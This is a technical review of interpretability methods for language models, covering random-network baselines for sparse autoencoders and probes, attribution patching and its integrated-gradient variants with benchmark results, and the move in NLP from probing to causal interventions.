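The chance score is 0.5 for sparse probing. It is also 0.5 for auto-interpretability, because half of the test passages activate the latent. For reconstruction it is 0, the score for always predicting the average activation. Causal editing has no obvious chance score, but an edit that did nothing should get about 0.5, because the score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at preserving the others.

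| Measure | Chance | Trained SAE | Best baseline | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 93% |
| Auto-interpretability | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 93% |
| Sparse probing | 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 86% |
| Causal editing | about 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | all of it |

Sparse probing results vary by layer and model. In the paper's other comparisons on Gemma and Llama 3 8B, the best baseline achieved 75% to 99% of the trained SAE's advantage. A dictionary of more than 70,000 latents will probably contain a few that happen to match any given concept, even if their directions are untrained.

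These figures make it hard to treat any of the scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features. They are weaker evidence that SAEs learn nothing useful, because no single baseline did well on everything. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 in probing but only about 0.55 in causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 in probing and 0.73 in causal editing. In repeated runs, trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. The paper's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is therefore too strong.

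The baselines could also learn more than their names suggest. Auto-interpretability depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the baseline that scored 0.87 had a trainable encoder. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the latents scored above 0.7.

Training can also change a soft-frozen direction a lot. The result might combine 0.8 of the random starting direction with 0.6 of a real feature at right angles to it, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine similarity with that feature would then be 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to the starting direction from 0.8 to 0.95, which still allows about 0.31 of a real feature, the causal editing score fell only from 0.73 to 0.68. The soft-frozen decoder therefore does not need much freedom, but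 its directions can still be much closer to real features than random directions typically are.

The language model was fully trained in all of these comparisons, so even a random encoder receives activations that contain what Gemma has learned. Heap and colleagues tested whether the scores depend on the transformer's training, while Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they depend on the SAE's training. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs, which seems right.

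### Dead salmon and null models

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same kind of problem and repeats the experiment on BERT with random weights, using 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews. At every layer, some of the main directions of variation in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive, at the usual threshold of p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

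The standard correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations, as the paper acknowledges. The harder cases are effects that are large compared with guessing but not compared with a random network. For these, it proposes to repeat the whole analysis on B random versions of the network and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

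If none of 100 random networks does as well as the trained one, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty random networks are enough to get below 0.05.

The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks for each. On film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random BERTs. On parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already present in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers.

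The last test concerned a claim that language models develop a map of the world. Probes on the word vectors of Pythia-160m could predict about 45% of the variation in places' coordinates. When the vectors passed through random layers, this fell to about 38% by the last layer. The figure stayed higher in the trained layers, and by the last layer the difference was clearly significant. The model had therefore learned something about geography beyond what was in its word vectors, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

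The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- The result varies with the data, the random seed or the settings, or comes from uncorrected multiple tests.
- Even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network badly.
- Several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another, for example when they can read a concept from the activations and conclude that the network computes it.

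The correlations and the probe on the random BERT combine the first and last of these. Random networks are most helpful against mismatched claims. They are less useful when several explanations fit, which the paper describes as the deepest problem, because each of them could outperform a random network. Causal methods also need a comparison with random networks, since some of them can find explanations there too.

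*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends null models other than a fully random network. Keeping the word vectors and randomising the layers, as in the geography test, shows what the layers add. Randomising a single block tests whether that block matters, and using a partly trained network shows whether the finding depends on later training. Several of these tests take no more than one run of the network, so computing time is a weak reason to omit them.

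### How the lesson spread

The dates and citations suggest that vision and NLP researchers developed this check separately. Zhang and Bowman published in September 2018, and Adebayo and colleagues published their saliency paper in October without citing any of the NLP work with untrained encoders. The two lines of work do share some sources. Both 2018 papers cite a study showing that untrained image networks already capture a good deal about images. Adebayo and colleagues took the idea for their shuffled-label test from a 2017 paper by Chiyuan Zhang and others, which showed that networks can memorise random labels. Hewitt and Liang cite the same paper when they explain how control tasks differ from it, but they do not cite the saliency tests.

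SAE researchers seem to have taken the check from computer vision. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues for it but do not mention Zhang and Bowman or Hewitt and Liang. Korznikov and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues but none of the older papers, although their title echoes Adebayo and colleagues' title. Olah had wanted to distance his work from saliency maps, but a critique of those maps became the model for testing SAEs, one of the field's main tools.

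Bricken and colleagues used a random transformer as a control in 2023, so the mechanistic interpretability community already had this method before Heap and colleagues' work. But researchers seem to have relearned why random networks do so well. NLP researchers had known since 2018 that an untrained network preserves the identity of words and that a probe can exploit this. Anyone familiar with that result could have guessed that an SAE on a random transformer would find latents for single words. Heap and colleagues may have known about it, but they present their explanation as speculation and test it on artificial data without citing the earlier experiments.

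More recent work credits NLP research. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the comparison with random networks to early probing research as well as to saliency maps. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues included control tasks and the selectivity formula in their review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, and credited both to Hewitt and Liang.

The same month, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted control tasks to models that reason in steps. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from the written reasoning will lead to the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled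 labels, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

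## Gradient attribution in the search for circuits

Chris Olah chose the name "mechanistic interpretability" to set his work apart from saliency maps, many of which are computed from gradients. In early 2022 he suggested to Neel Nanda, then a colleague at Anthropic, that gradients could speed up activation patching. Nanda developed the idea into attribution patching, and variants of it are now a standard way to look for circuits. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) present CircuitKIT, a software library with thirteen search methods, in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Three of the library's six best-tested methods are forms of attribution patching, including the recommended default.

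### From a patch to a gradient

GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so activation patching at every head and position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs of the model. *Attribution Patching* (Nanda, 2023) estimates that gradients make this about 30,000 times faster.

The shortcut follows from a standard piece of calculus. Take "The keys to the cabinet" as the clean prompt, on which the model behaves as usual, and "The key to the cabinet" as the corrupted prompt, which supplies the replacement values. Hold everything in the clean run fixed except one activation a. The margin m, by which the model prefers "are" to "is", then depends only on a. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

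m(a_corrupted) = m(a_clean) + (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a + terms in higher powers of the difference

Dropping the higher terms and subtracting m(a_clean) from both sides leaves

effect(a) ≈ (a_corrupted − a_clean) · ∂m/∂a

Activation patching measures the left side. The right side is a first-order estimate of it, which assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate as at the clean value. The estimate is exact if m is linear in a, and becomes less accurate the more m curves between the two values.

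Compare this with "gradient times input", one of the simplest ways to score the words of a sentence. With a reference input x′, the score is

score of word i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂m/∂xᵢ

The two formulas differ only in sign if an internal activation replaces the word vector and the corrupted value replaces the reference. If the reference is zero, the score estimates the effect of deleting the word's vector. Nanda also tried a zero reference inside the model, by multiplying each attention weight by its gradient. He called this "pretty janky" but liked that it needs no corrupted prompt, so it works on any text.

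Nanda tested attribution patching on GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model completes a sentence with the right name. The estimates agreed well with real patches for individual attention heads, including their queries, keys and values (the vectors that determine which tokens a head attends to and what it copies from them), but were poor for the first MLP and for the whole residual stream. One cause is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each component uses it. Making the whole vector slightly longer therefore changes nothing, and the gradient in that direction is zero. Patching one head usually makes a small change in some other direction, but patching the entire stream can make a large change in this direction, which the gradient does not capture.

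Nanda recommended attribution patching for generating hypotheses that researchers would then test more rigorously. He argued that, for this purpose, missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because researchers can catch false positives with activation patching.

### When the gradient is zero

Gradients can miss an important component entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan illustrated this with a one-line function when they introduced integrated gradients in 2017:

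f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function therefore rises with slope 1 until x reaches 1, then stays flat at 1. Suppose x is an activation with a clean value of 2 and a corrupted value of 0. Patching lowers the output from f(2) = 1 to f(0) = 0, so the true effect is −1. But the function is flat at 2, so the gradient there is 0.

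| Method | Calculation | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | f(0) − f(2) | −1 |
| Gradient at the clean value | (0 − 2) × 0 | 0 |
| Gradient at the corrupted value | (0 − 2) × 1 | −2 |
| Integrated gradients | (0 − 2) × ½ | −1 |
| Integrated gradients, five steps | (0 − 2) × 0.4 | −0.8 |
| Average of the gradients at both ends | (0 − 2) × ½ | −1 |

Integrated gradients recover the true effect because they average the slope along the whole path, which is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the other half. In practice, researchers approximate this average with a few points. With five steps, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, two of the slopes are 1 and three are 0, which gives an estimate of −0.8. Averaging the slopes at just the two ends gives the true effect here, but only because the bend lies exactly halfway.

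Researchers call this problem saturation. It occurs in transformers when, for example, a head already puts nearly all its attention on one word. A slight change to the head's query hardly changes the attention, so the gradient is close to zero, but replacing the query altogether might shift the attention to another word.

The direction of the patch also matters. Nanda's main version inserts clean values into the corrupted run and takes the gradient there. For this function, it would estimate an effect of 2 when the true effect is 1, but the component would at least get a real patch later.

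### Scoring connections

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the estimate to edges, the connections between components. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input, then keeps the edges with the largest scores. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so EAP saves considerable computation compared with patching each edge separately.

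Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an automated search that uses real patches to decide which edges it can remove. They measured how well each method recovered circuits that other researchers had already worked out by hand for three tasks: choosing the right name, completing the documentation of a Python function, and giving an end year later than the start year in sentences about, say, a war. EAP did best on two tasks and ACDC on the third.

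EAP thus outperformed ACDC, which measures patching effects directly, even though EAP's estimates of those effects were inaccurate. On the Python task, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the true effects (R² = 0.27) and were too large by a factor of about two. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the handmade circuits are imperfect. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone, which suggests using gradients to narrow the search and real patches to finish it.

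Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, recommend a similar division of labour in *AtP* (2024). On a 1,024-token prompt, DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position, far too many to patch one by one. They therefore rank components by the gradient estimate and patch only the top ones. This answers much of the old complaint about saliency maps, since researchers can check the highest gradient scores instead of taking them on trust. They can still miss a component that matters if its score is too low for it to be patched.

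Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons for such misses and proposed a remedy for each, calling the improved method AtP\*. One reason is saturated attention. When a query or key changes, AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all heads takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

The other source of error is cancellation. A component can raise the correct answer's score directly and lower it through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient exaggerates the indirect effect by 11%, to −0.999, the estimated total drops to 0.001, and the component looks a hundred times less important than it is. AtP\* repeats the estimate once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute values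 of the results. A component hidden by cancellation in one estimate can then still show up in the others.

They tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion weights, counting how many runs it took to find and confirm the most important components. The prompts included one about cities and countries and a pair of unrelated passages. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative outside its own family, including patching random groups of components, and AtP\* usually improved on it. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so it does not seem to need carefully matched prompts. Averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of blocking layers, because a component whose effects cancel on one prompt often has a visible effect on another.

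### Integrated gradients return

Nanda was familiar with attribution research when he wrote his post. He named integrated gradients as his favourite gradient-based method and noted that it "easily transfers to model internals". He also praised *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article by Olah and others. That article applied attribution to hidden activations, so Olah had never rejected attribution altogether. Nanda listed saturation among the likely failures of attribution patching but did not use integrated gradients to correct it.

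Syed and colleagues do not mention integrated gradients in their main text. Kramár and colleagues credit the Taylor estimate to Nanda and to two papers from 2016 and 2017, both about reducing the computation that image networks need. The estimate therefore has origins in engineering as well as in explainability.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made the link to attribution explicit. They call EAP's formula "essentially identical" to gradient times input with a reference, and cite Sundararajan, Taly and Yan for the remedy. Their method, EAP-IG, replaces EAP's single gradient with the average gradient over inputs blended from the clean and corrupted prompts. The borrowing was open and involved people from both communities, as Belinkov had helped to organise BlackboxNLP and Nanda suggested one of the paper's comparisons. Even so, the fix came more than a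 year after Nanda's post, which already contained both the problem and the method that would address it.

EAP-IG also removes a restriction on how researchers measure a patch's effect. A popular measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after a patch:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log [P(t) / Q(t)]

P is the intact model's distribution and Q is the patched model's. The divergence is useful because it can be computed without a list of right and wrong answers. But EAP takes its gradient in the clean run, before any patch, where Q equals P. The divergence there is 0, the lowest value it can take, so its gradient is zero and every edge gets a score of 0, however important it is. Syed and colleagues had avoided the measure for this reason. EAP-IG takes most of its gradients at blended inputs, such as a vector partway between "keys" and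 "key". The model's predictions there differ from P, so the gradients can be nonzero.

Hanna and colleagues compared the methods on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They judged each circuit by its faithfulness, the share of the model's performance that remains when all edges outside the circuit take their corrupted values. On subject-verb agreement, with prompts such as "The keys on the cabinet", EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the task depends on, and many of the heads it selected had no incoming connection in the circuit. Removing these dead ends left the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits empty. EAP-IG gave the missing edge a high score and avoided the problem.

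EAP-IG's advantage varied by task. Its circuits were more faithful by at least 0.2 at every size for matching capitals to countries, and by about 0.1 for choosing a later year. On the name task, both methods levelled off at around 0.6 when scored by the difference between the two names, while circuits from real patches soon passed 0.8. EAP-IG did not level off this way when scored by KL divergence. In GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, EAP-IG was again better wherever the two methods clearly differed.

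EAP-IG's estimates of patching effects did not have a consistently lower average error, but they correlated more strongly with the true effects and were better at identifying the few dozen most important edges. The remaining errors may come from the way EAP-IG blends the input. In the ReLU example, the path runs through values of the one activation that changes. Blending the input changes every activation in the model at once, whereas a patch changes only one edge.

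Hanna and colleagues found that three steps were enough for EAP-IG, and used five, whereas Sundararajan, Taly and Yan had recommended between 20 and 300 for integrated gradients. One possible reason is that a clean and a corrupted sentence are much closer together than a photograph and the black image often used as its baseline. Averaging the gradients at the two prompts, a comparison Nanda had suggested, matched or beat EAP-IG on every task except agreement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from including the gradient at the corrupted prompt.

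*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the straight path still runs through saturated regions. For one edge on the name task, the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. The method instead chooses each step by following a gradient that brings the model's output closer to its output on the corrupted input. Across six datasets and three sizes of GPT-2, this raised faithfulness by up to 17.7%, but took roughly twice as much compute as EAP-IG. The results are more convincing than the explanation, because including a flat stretch of the path is not in itself an error. In the ReLU example, half the path is flat, and integrated gradients give the right answer because they include that half.

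### Results on a common benchmark

Most of these comparisons used small models and tasks chosen separately for each paper. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides a common benchmark with four models, the largest being Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are choosing names, arithmetic, questions about the colour of an object and school science questions. Several of the organisers, including Belinkov and Wiegreffe, come from the NLP community.

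For a circuit C in a model N, they calculate

f(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

Here m is the margin between the two possible answers, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its corrupted value. A circuit that matches the full model scores 1. Since a method can produce a circuit of any size, they calculate f at sizes from 0.1% of the edges upwards and plot the results as a curve. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between this curve and the line at 1, so 0 is perfect. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD suits researchers who want to explain everything the model does, including the effects of components that work against the right answer, while CPR suits those who want to find the components that help.

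EAP-IG had the best average on both measures. On CMD, its lead over plain EAP was slight. Across the eleven combinations of model and task, EAP-IG averaged 0.068 and EAP 0.075, compared with about 0.7 for random circuits. EAP was better on some tasks, including the harder science questions. On CPR, EAP-IG was ahead in all eleven cases. It reached 3.20 on the name task in Gemma 2 2B, so its circuits favored the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did, which makes them good at the task but a poor description of the model.

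Exact patching of edges, which all these gradient methods approximate, had a CMD of 0.02 on the names task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen 2.5. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small model to contain a known circuit, so they could check each edge against the truth. On a scale where 1 is perfect, exact patching scored 0.28, which is worse than the 0.44 from assigning edges random scores, while EAP-IG scored 0.71. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap.

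The 2025 BlackboxNLP shared task invited others to improve on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered the circuit track with eight methods. Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods, and their strongest entry averaged the edge scores from EAP, two versions of EAP-IG and a learned mask. The mask is trained to preserve the model's behaviour with as few edges as possible.

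Nikankin and colleagues noticed that an edge's EAP-IG score could be positive on some examples of a task and negative on others. They recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training data and dropped edges whose scores had unstable signs. They also changed how they assembled the remaining edges into a circuit. Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges.

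The table gives CMD for two of the tasks. Lower scores are better, and a dash means there is no result. The two versions of EAP-IG differ in whether they blend the inputs or the activations.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen 2.5 | Colours, Qwen 2.5 | Colours, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
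| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Averaged scores (Mondorf) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – |
| Stable signs (Nikankin) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 |

The new entries barely changed CMD where it was already low, but their gains in CPR were larger. On names in GPT-2 small, the averaged scores reached a CPR of 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG. However, the stable-sign method was far worse than plain EAP on colour questions in Llama, and path scoring had a CMD of 0.57 on names in Qwen, not much better than random. Arad and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing all the submissions as at least comparable to the strongest earlier methods.

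Syed and colleagues first presented EAP at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop on attribution, then published the paper in the 2024 BlackboxNLP proceedings. EAP was a baseline in the BlackboxNLP shared task in 2025.

### Other attribution methods

Circuit researchers have also adopted layer-wise relevance propagation, which dates from 2015 and was first used to explain image classifiers. It passes the output's score backwards through the network, using a different rule to divide it at each kind of layer. A recent method called RelP uses these rules in place of the ordinary gradient in attribution patching. It is meant to give a better estimate than a raw gradient, without the repeated runs that integrated gradients need. CircuitKIT includes RelP, but Seth and colleagues list the method as a research tool that they have validated only on the name task in GPT-2.

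Contextual decomposition, which NLP researchers used in 2019 to study how LSTMs handle grammatical number, has had a similar revival. CircuitKIT applies it to transformer components instead of the words of a sentence. Its implementation is among the library's six best-tested methods and needs no corrupted prompt.

### Problems that came with the method

Attribution researchers have never agreed on the right reference input. They have tried vectors of all zeros, vectors of all ones and random examples from the training data, and each can give a different explanation. Circuit researchers can use a real sentence that differs from the clean one in one respect. This is a better reference because the model handles it normally and the difference has a clear meaning.

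Researchers still have to choose the corrupted sentence, and the choice affects exact patching as much as it affects gradients. In the ReLU example, a corrupted value of 1.5 instead of 0 would leave the output unchanged, so the activation would seem not to matter. In a more practical example from Mueller and colleagues, if the corrupted prompt in the name task contains a random new name, the circuit found will be the one that prefers the right name to a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found little consensus on how to corrupt a prompt or measure the result. Writing good pairs is also laborious, which, according to Seth and colleagues, has largely confined circuit discovery to a few familiar tasks.

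In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue that the circuits researchers find reflect the design of the prompts as well as the task. Their method ranks components without using corrupted prompts. It collects gradients with respect to the model's weights for many paraphrases of the same prompts and looks for directions the gradients share, which should reflect the task rather than the wording. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were comparable to or better than those of EAP and EAP-IG. However, the researchers still need corrupted prompts to evaluate each ranking, because they do this by replacing the top components' activations with corrupted ones. They have also tested the method only on small models, and it still relies on gradients.

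Attribution methods also disagree about which edges in a circuit matter, just as NLP researchers had already found that they disagree about which words in a text matter. On the agreement task, EAP and EAP-IG disagreed about an edge without which the circuit did not work at all. A shared benchmark helps to settle such disagreements, but its results depend on how it removes the rest of the model. Seth and colleagues warn that changing the removal method, for example from average values to corrupted ones, can reverse the ranking of the attribution methods. MIB uses corrupted values throughout, and its organisers acknowledge that this favours methods that also use them.

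Gradients introduced the problem of local linearity, and researchers have made the most progress on it, with integrated gradients and the fixes in AtP\*. But even if they estimated each patch perfectly, all these methods would still score components one at a time. In Nanda's example, a model needs two features together, so restoring either one alone in a corrupted run does nothing and both appear unimportant. Redundant parts, such as the backup heads in GPT-2's name circuit, can also appear unimportant when researchers remove them one at a time, because the others compensate. Exact patching has the same limitation, which may partly explain why it did so poorly in MIB. Learned masks adjust many edges at once and should handle such cases better, but the one that Mueller and colleagues tested did not beat EAP-IG overall.

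## From decoding information to intervening on it

A model can contain information that it never uses. For example, a model's hidden state might consist of two numbers, *a* and *b*, which are both 1 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular. The model outputs "are" if *a* is 1 and "is" if *a* is 0, regardless of *b*. A probe trained on *b* identifies whether the subject is singular or plural 100% of the time, but patching *b* with its value from another sentence never changes the verb. Patching *a* changes the verb every time if the new value comes from a sentence whose subject has the opposite number.

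The researcher has to change the state and see what the model does. A better probe would not help, because b does encode number, and neither would control tasks, which test whether a probe has memorised its labels. NLP researchers worked out that they needed to intervene between about 2017 and 2021. Mechanistic interpretability researchers relied on interventions from early on, but the same objection was later raised against the tools they use to read activations, and interventions turned out to have problems of their own.

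### Presence and use in NLP probing

According to Belinkov's 2021 review, *Probing Classifiers*, early probing papers mostly assumed that a model uses what a probe finds. One early reason to doubt this was a 2017 machine translation study, cited by Belinkov, in which the probe's performance did not match the translation system's. Another was *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), a study of Basque, which found that an LSTM's state largely contained the information needed for the right suffix even when the model predicted a wrong one.

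In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether an LSTM uses the information a probe decodes from it. They paused the LSTM just after it had processed the subject of a sentence and applied a probe for grammatical number. They then changed the hidden state and memory cell slightly, in the direction that moved the probe's output closer to the correct answer, and let the LSTM process the rest of the sentence. This raised its accuracy in choosing the verb from 78.1% to 85.4% on the test sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% on grammatical nonsense sentences. The experiment showed that changes along the probe's direction could affect the verb, but it was not a way to build a better model, because the researchers supplied the correct answer.

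Two years later, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether a model encodes a property only when its task requires it. They trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one training set, they kept only the pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any answer. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

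Probes detected tense almost equally well whether or not it could have helped the model with its task. For one LSTM, probe accuracy was 82.8% when tense was useless and 82.9% when it might have been useful, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the word vectors the models started with. With random word vectors, probe accuracy for an LSTM trained on all the data fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. Even then, accuracy was about the same whether or not the task could involve tense.

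Ravichander and colleagues also tried an artificial task in which a model compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe still detected the "c" with accuracy well above chance. Smaller models encoded less of this information, perhaps because they had less capacity. The experiments show that a model may encode a property that its task does not require, but they do not show whether the models trained on ordinary pairs used tense at all.

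Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, addressed use by deleting information. (The "colleagues" are Jacovi and Goldberg, who had just argued for separating faithfulness from plausibility.) They trained a linear probe with weights w to predict a property from BERT's last hidden state h, then removed the direction the probe relied on:

h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

The probe is useless after this change because w·h′ = 0. But another probe may find the property along a different direction, so the researchers repeatedly trained a new probe and removed its direction until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

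| Property | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy | Words predicted before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 264 | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 585 | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5% | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
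| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe found phrase boundaries easily, but removing them did no harm, as with b in the toy model. Parts of speech clearly matter, since removing them did far more damage than removing random directions. The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks, because removing them left only 30 of each vector's 768 dimensions. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from removal, though six points are too few to rule one out.

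The finding about phrase boundaries also depends on the setting. For the results in the table, the input included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers masked that word, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.4. BERT therefore seems to use phrase ends slightly when predicting a masked word. It may also use them in earlier layers, which removal at the last layer would not reveal.

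Removing a probe's direction can also delete the wrong information, because a probe for one property may rely on others that correlate with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) analyses this problem mathematically. Elazar and colleagues had anticipated it, and tested for it by giving BERT the deleted labels back as extra input and retraining its output layer. Performance recovered for most properties, but only to 73.8% for grammatical relations, which suggests that the procedure had removed other information as well.

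By 2021, NLP researchers had mixed evidence on whether models use the information that probes find. Belinkov contrasts Giulianelli and colleagues, whose probe found information the model used, with Elazar and colleagues, whose probes sometimes found information the model did not use. He also cites a study in which models tended to rely on properties that were easy to extract. He recommends an intervention to test whether a model uses a property, but accepts that a probe alone is enough to learn what a representation contains.

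### The same objection to newer tools

Mechanistic interpretability researchers have often used the logit lens, which an anonymous blogger introduced on LessWrong in 2020. It applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer to show which next word the model would choose if it skipped the remaining layers. The method trains no weights of its own, so it cannot memorise labels as a probe can. But later layers may not use the information it shows, or may overwrite it. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite several critics, including Nanda, who consider the logit lens a largely incomplete causal explanation.

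Linear probes also returned, often to look for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. SAE latents are learned without labels, but they raise the same question as probes, which is whether the model uses the information. A latent that is active on plural nouns shows that the activations distinguish plural nouns, but neither the latent nor a label written for it by a language model shows that the model uses the distinction. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that recent calls to validate SAEs with interventions resemble what Giulianelli and Elazar had already done for probes. Some SAE researchers considered effects on the output from the start. Marks and colleagues, for example, chose latents for their circuits by their estimated effect on the output, which was not the default in probing papers in 2018.

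### Where activation patching came from

Two NLP papers from April 2020 contain what researchers now call activation patching. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, took the idea from causal statistics. Suppose a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the mediator can be a neuron or an attention head.

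Their subject was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The total effect of changing the word is the proportional increase, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To find the share that passes through one neuron z, the researchers kept "nurse" in the input and set only z to the value it takes for "man":

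indirect effect(z) = ratio(nurse, with z from man) / ratio(nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues found that relatively few components accounted for much of the effect. Researchers can observe a language model's output for the same sentence both with and without an intervention, whereas nobody in a clinical trial can both take and not take the drug.

In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) asked whether BERT followed a particular algorithm for inferring one sentence from another. The algorithm first works out how two nouns are related, then reverses the relation if the sentence contains "not". For example, if children are holding flowers, they are holding plants, but if they are not holding plants, they are not holding flowers.

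Geiger and colleagues used probes to find the noun relation at nearly all of the 36 places they examined, so the probes could not show which one mattered. They therefore chose one promising place and swapped its vector between every pair of their 2,678 examples, about 7 million swaps. They then searched for groups of examples within which every swap had the effect the algorithm predicted. The largest groups had 98, 63, 47 and 37 members. If swaps had random effects, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be below one in a hundred million. Even the largest group was under 4% of the dataset, though, which is why the title includes the word "partially".

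Geiger and colleagues cite Vig and colleagues, so the two papers were not fully independent, though they use the technique for different purposes. By August 2021, the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* was explaining Vig and colleagues' method to other NLP researchers.

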